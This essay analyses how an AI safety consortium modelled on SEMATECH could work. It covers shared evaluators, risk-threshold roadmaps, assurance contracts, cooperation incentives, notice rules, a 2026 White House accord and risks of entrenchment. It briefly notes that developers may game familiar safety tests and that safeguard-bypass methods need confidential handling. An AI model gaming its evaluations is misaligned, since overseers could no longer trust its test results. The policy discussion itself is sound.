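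Research through common suppliers looks like the best part of SEMATECH to copy, with outside evaluators and makers of safety tools in place of the chip-equipment makers. Every developer needs good tests for biological and cyber risks, and few customers choose a model for its maker's virology tests. An outside evaluator can also learn from several developers without telling any of them about the others, just as chip-equipment makers learned from several chipmakers.

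SEMATECH usually backed a single supplier of each kind of machine, but an AI consortium would need to pay for several evaluators. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that simple design choices can make tests of an AI system's values give very different results, and warns that developers may game a test they know well.

Unlike toolmakers, evaluators also judge their customers. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient with it. Payment from a common fund would make the evaluator less dependent on any single company, though still dependent on the industry.

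Developers might also work jointly with chip suppliers. Brundage says many developers would like chips that make models harder to steal, but when Brundage wrote, the protected part of such chips was too small for a full-sized model. No developer had much influence over Nvidia, because they were all competing for its chips. SEMATECH's members could get toolmakers to accept common standards partly because many toolmakers needed their orders. Nvidia does not need AI developers' orders in the same way, so Brundage thinks governments would probably have to push Nvidia as well.

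If AI developers published a roadmap like the chip industry's, they would reveal future products and might speed up the race. Their shared roadmap could instead set out which tests and safeguards should be ready before models reach particular abilities. *The Singapore Consensus* describes such risk thresholds as something even competitors might want to share.

Tying the roadmap to abilities rather than dates would also suit a field whose speed is hard to predict. But a safety roadmap, like the chip industry's, would be voluntary. Even if an evaluator had a test ready on time, a developer could release its model without running the test.

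### Why outsiders should get the results early

SEMATECH used its holdback to give members an advantage over other chipmakers. A safety consortium should instead help non-members use its results as early as possible, because their accidents can hurt everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what they all stood to gain.

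Helping a rival become safer has a Cold War precedent. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Some results would still need protection, such as a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards, which helps attackers as well as defenders. The consortium should not simply publish such a method, but it could share it in confidence with any developer able to use it and keep it safe, including one that pays no dues. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues more broadly that giving more defenders capable tools makes systems safer. NVIDIA would sell more chips if more people ran advanced models, but the argument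 is reasonable for a flaw that many developers share.

If a safety consortium gives its results away, companies have one less reason to pay for membership. Most SEMATECH members stayed after it suspended its holdback on equipment sales to non-members, which is mildly reassuring, but they kept a shorter head start that a safety consortium would also give up.

Brundage suggests another solution, an *assurance contract*, under which nobody has to contribute until enough others have signed. Suppose each of three developers would get 50 cents of value from every dollar of joint research, whether or not it helped pay for it. If two are going ahead anyway, the third does better by staying out. But if the research happens only when all three sign, a developer that refuses gets nothing, while one that signs pays 33 cents for 50 cents of value, so each should sign. This works only if the others would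 abandon the project when one refuses, which they may be unwilling to do if the research is urgent.

### Trust and notice before leaving

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The conditions are that each company expects the others to cooperate, gains a lot if all of them do, loses a lot if none does, risks little by cooperating alone, and gains little by taking advantage of the others.

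These conditions come from a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

A company gets *a* if both companies cooperate, *b* if only it cooperates, *c* if only the other cooperates, and *d* if neither does.

Suppose two developers are deciding whether to tell each other about their safety failures. Each gains 10 if both do so and nothing if neither does. A developer that reports alone loses 5, and one that only listens gains 12. Each developer therefore does better by keeping quiet, however much it trusts the other. If a penalty cuts the gain for only listening from 12 to 8, a developer should report when it thinks the other is at least 72 percent likely to do the same. If the developers also begin with minor failures, so that one reporting alone loses only 1, any probability above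 one-third is enough.

SEMATECH's fixed dues limited what a member could gain by holding back, and its two-year notice rule gave members some confidence that the others would keep paying. Askell and colleagues recommend that AI developers increase openness gradually, so that no single step is very risky.

Two years' notice would be too long for AI. In the scenario that Gan uses, a lab working at full speed needs only 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so a developer that gave notice at the start would still be a member at the end. The requirement would also be too weak if departing developers owed only dues, because they could stop sharing anything useful on the first day of notice. Six months' notice might be enough for the budget, provided that the duty to keep secrets and report serious dangers continued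 after the developer left.

### How AI developers differ from chipmakers

SEMATECH's research could raise its members' profits by helping their factories waste fewer chips, but safety research may not do the same for AI developers. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can rarely judge how safe an AI system is, and that much of the harm it causes may fall on people who never bought it. Companies will therefore tend to spend too little on preventing that harm.

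Some safety work is profitable because businesses want models that follow instructions and resist attack. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* treats reliability as an unmet need that a newcomer could exploit. But a developer that can sell reliability has a reason to keep its methods secret. Developers may therefore find it easiest to share safety research that they all need but that no customer will pay extra for. This research also has the greatest need for dues or public money.

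The chipmakers also joined SEMATECH after losing billions of dollars, whereas AI developers would have to act before a comparable crisis. Chesbrough urges them to do so in *Competitor collaboration before a crisis*, a summary of his 2020 study with Sea Bez. Chemical companies began developing better operating practices together only after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, because they feared that another accident would bring severe restrictions or force plants to close.

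Chesbrough credited AI companies with starting earlier. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM set up the non-profit Partnership on AI in 2016. It studied good practice and informed the public, but it lacked a process that Chesbrough thought it needed for auditing members and holding them to its standards.

Fear of a crisis may get companies to cooperate, but they may need outside pressure to keep their promises. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants, more successful than the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, Responsible Care. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear institute's work and impose real penalties.

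AI developers now have a fairly weak agreement on audits. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and create a board committee to review the findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The reported terms have each company checking itself, although Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

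Safety findings can also embarrass a company or help someone sue it. Anonymous comparisons like SEMATECH's would work less well with three or four developers, because their researchers could often guess which model a result came from. Outside evaluators could publish combined results instead, and members could do much of their joint work on test methods rather than on one another's models. The risk of embarrassment does not always prevent publication, though. OpenAI and Anthropic let each other publish unflattering results from their exchange, which *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) describes as an attempt to find blind spots in each company's own testing.

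A stronger objection is that a rival might be able to use a good training idea almost at once, whereas a chip process was hard to copy without an expensive factory. Brundage proposes dividing sensitive knowledge among groups of staff so that one leak could not reveal everything, but admits that this might make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. It would be simpler to keep training methods out of the consortium, even if that ruled out some valuable research.

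AI also moves much faster than SEMATECH did. SEMATECH settled on its main activity only in its third year, and by then an AI consortium's first plan could be useless. However, an AI consortium would not need to build a factory. Its members could start with projects lasting a few months, run them on existing computers and review the list of projects several times a year. Brundage expects AI systems to do more of the safety research, which could speed up the joint work.

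The hardest difference to deal with may be the effect of foreign competition. Competition from Japan helped SEMATECH because its members could respond by making better chips together. But competition from China gives American AI developers a reason to hurry, and might turn a safety consortium into one that mainly builds better models. Frazier's proposal already leans toward building better models.

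Gan's model suggests how much that could matter. In its main scenario, three labs race at full speed and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If every lab has to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability falls to 53.6 percent. If they instead follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, it falls to 4.1 percent. These figures are not forecasts, since they rest on assumptions, including a starting risk taken from another group's scenario, but they illustrate how a consortium could produce useful safety research and still leave most of the danger in place. The White House accord has the same limitation because it does not restrict speed.

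Sharing research could in principle slow the race among AI developers. Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so each would have less reason to hurry. But companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The best response to foreign competition is probably to keep capability research out of the consortium and include foreign developers where the risk is low. Foreign developers could adopt the same incident definitions or help design verification methods without learning how American companies train their models. SEMATECH also eventually admitted foreign companies when they shared a problem with its American members.

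### Whether a consortium would entrench its founders

Critics may suspect that the leading developers want a safety consortium to protect their position. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download erode their commercial lead. The timing is suspicious, but companies would also give such warnings if they sincerely thought AI was becoming more dangerous.

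SEMATECH favoured its members by giving them early access to machines and charging latecomers back dues. The number of chip companies still grew rapidly, so these advantages did not close the industry to newcomers. This is only mildly reassuring for AI. A new chip company could design chips, pay someone else to make them and largely ignore SEMATECH, but a new AI developer may not be able to ignore a safety test that its customers or the government expect it to pass.

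Small developers would have less to fear if the consortium released its results to everyone and had no minimum dues. If dues were 0.1 percent of revenue, a company with $20 million in revenue would pay $20,000. The greater danger is that the founders would design tests around their own models and those tests would later become compulsory. Smaller companies and independent researchers should therefore help choose the projects, and others, rather than the consortium, should decide which models may be sold.

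The Institute for Progress wants the National Semiconductor Technology Center to choose long-term problems itself instead of following the industry's existing plans. An AI consortium could do the same with part of its budget. If it spent too much this way, it might lose members, as SEMATECH did when some thought its research no longer suited them. Public money could pay for work that the largest members would not choose.

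The charge applies much more strongly to the later stages of Brundage's plan, which are meant to put one project so far ahead that it can slow down for safety. Brundage recognises that this could concentrate power dangerously, so the plan would spread control more widely than the technology, through public consultation, broad approval for the most important decisions and some decision-makers chosen at random. Random selection would also help if a member with a secret project of its own tried to use its vote to delay the joint one. Brundage cites CERN as proof that many parties can govern one central facility, but CERN's members did not have to hand over their most valuable product to join.
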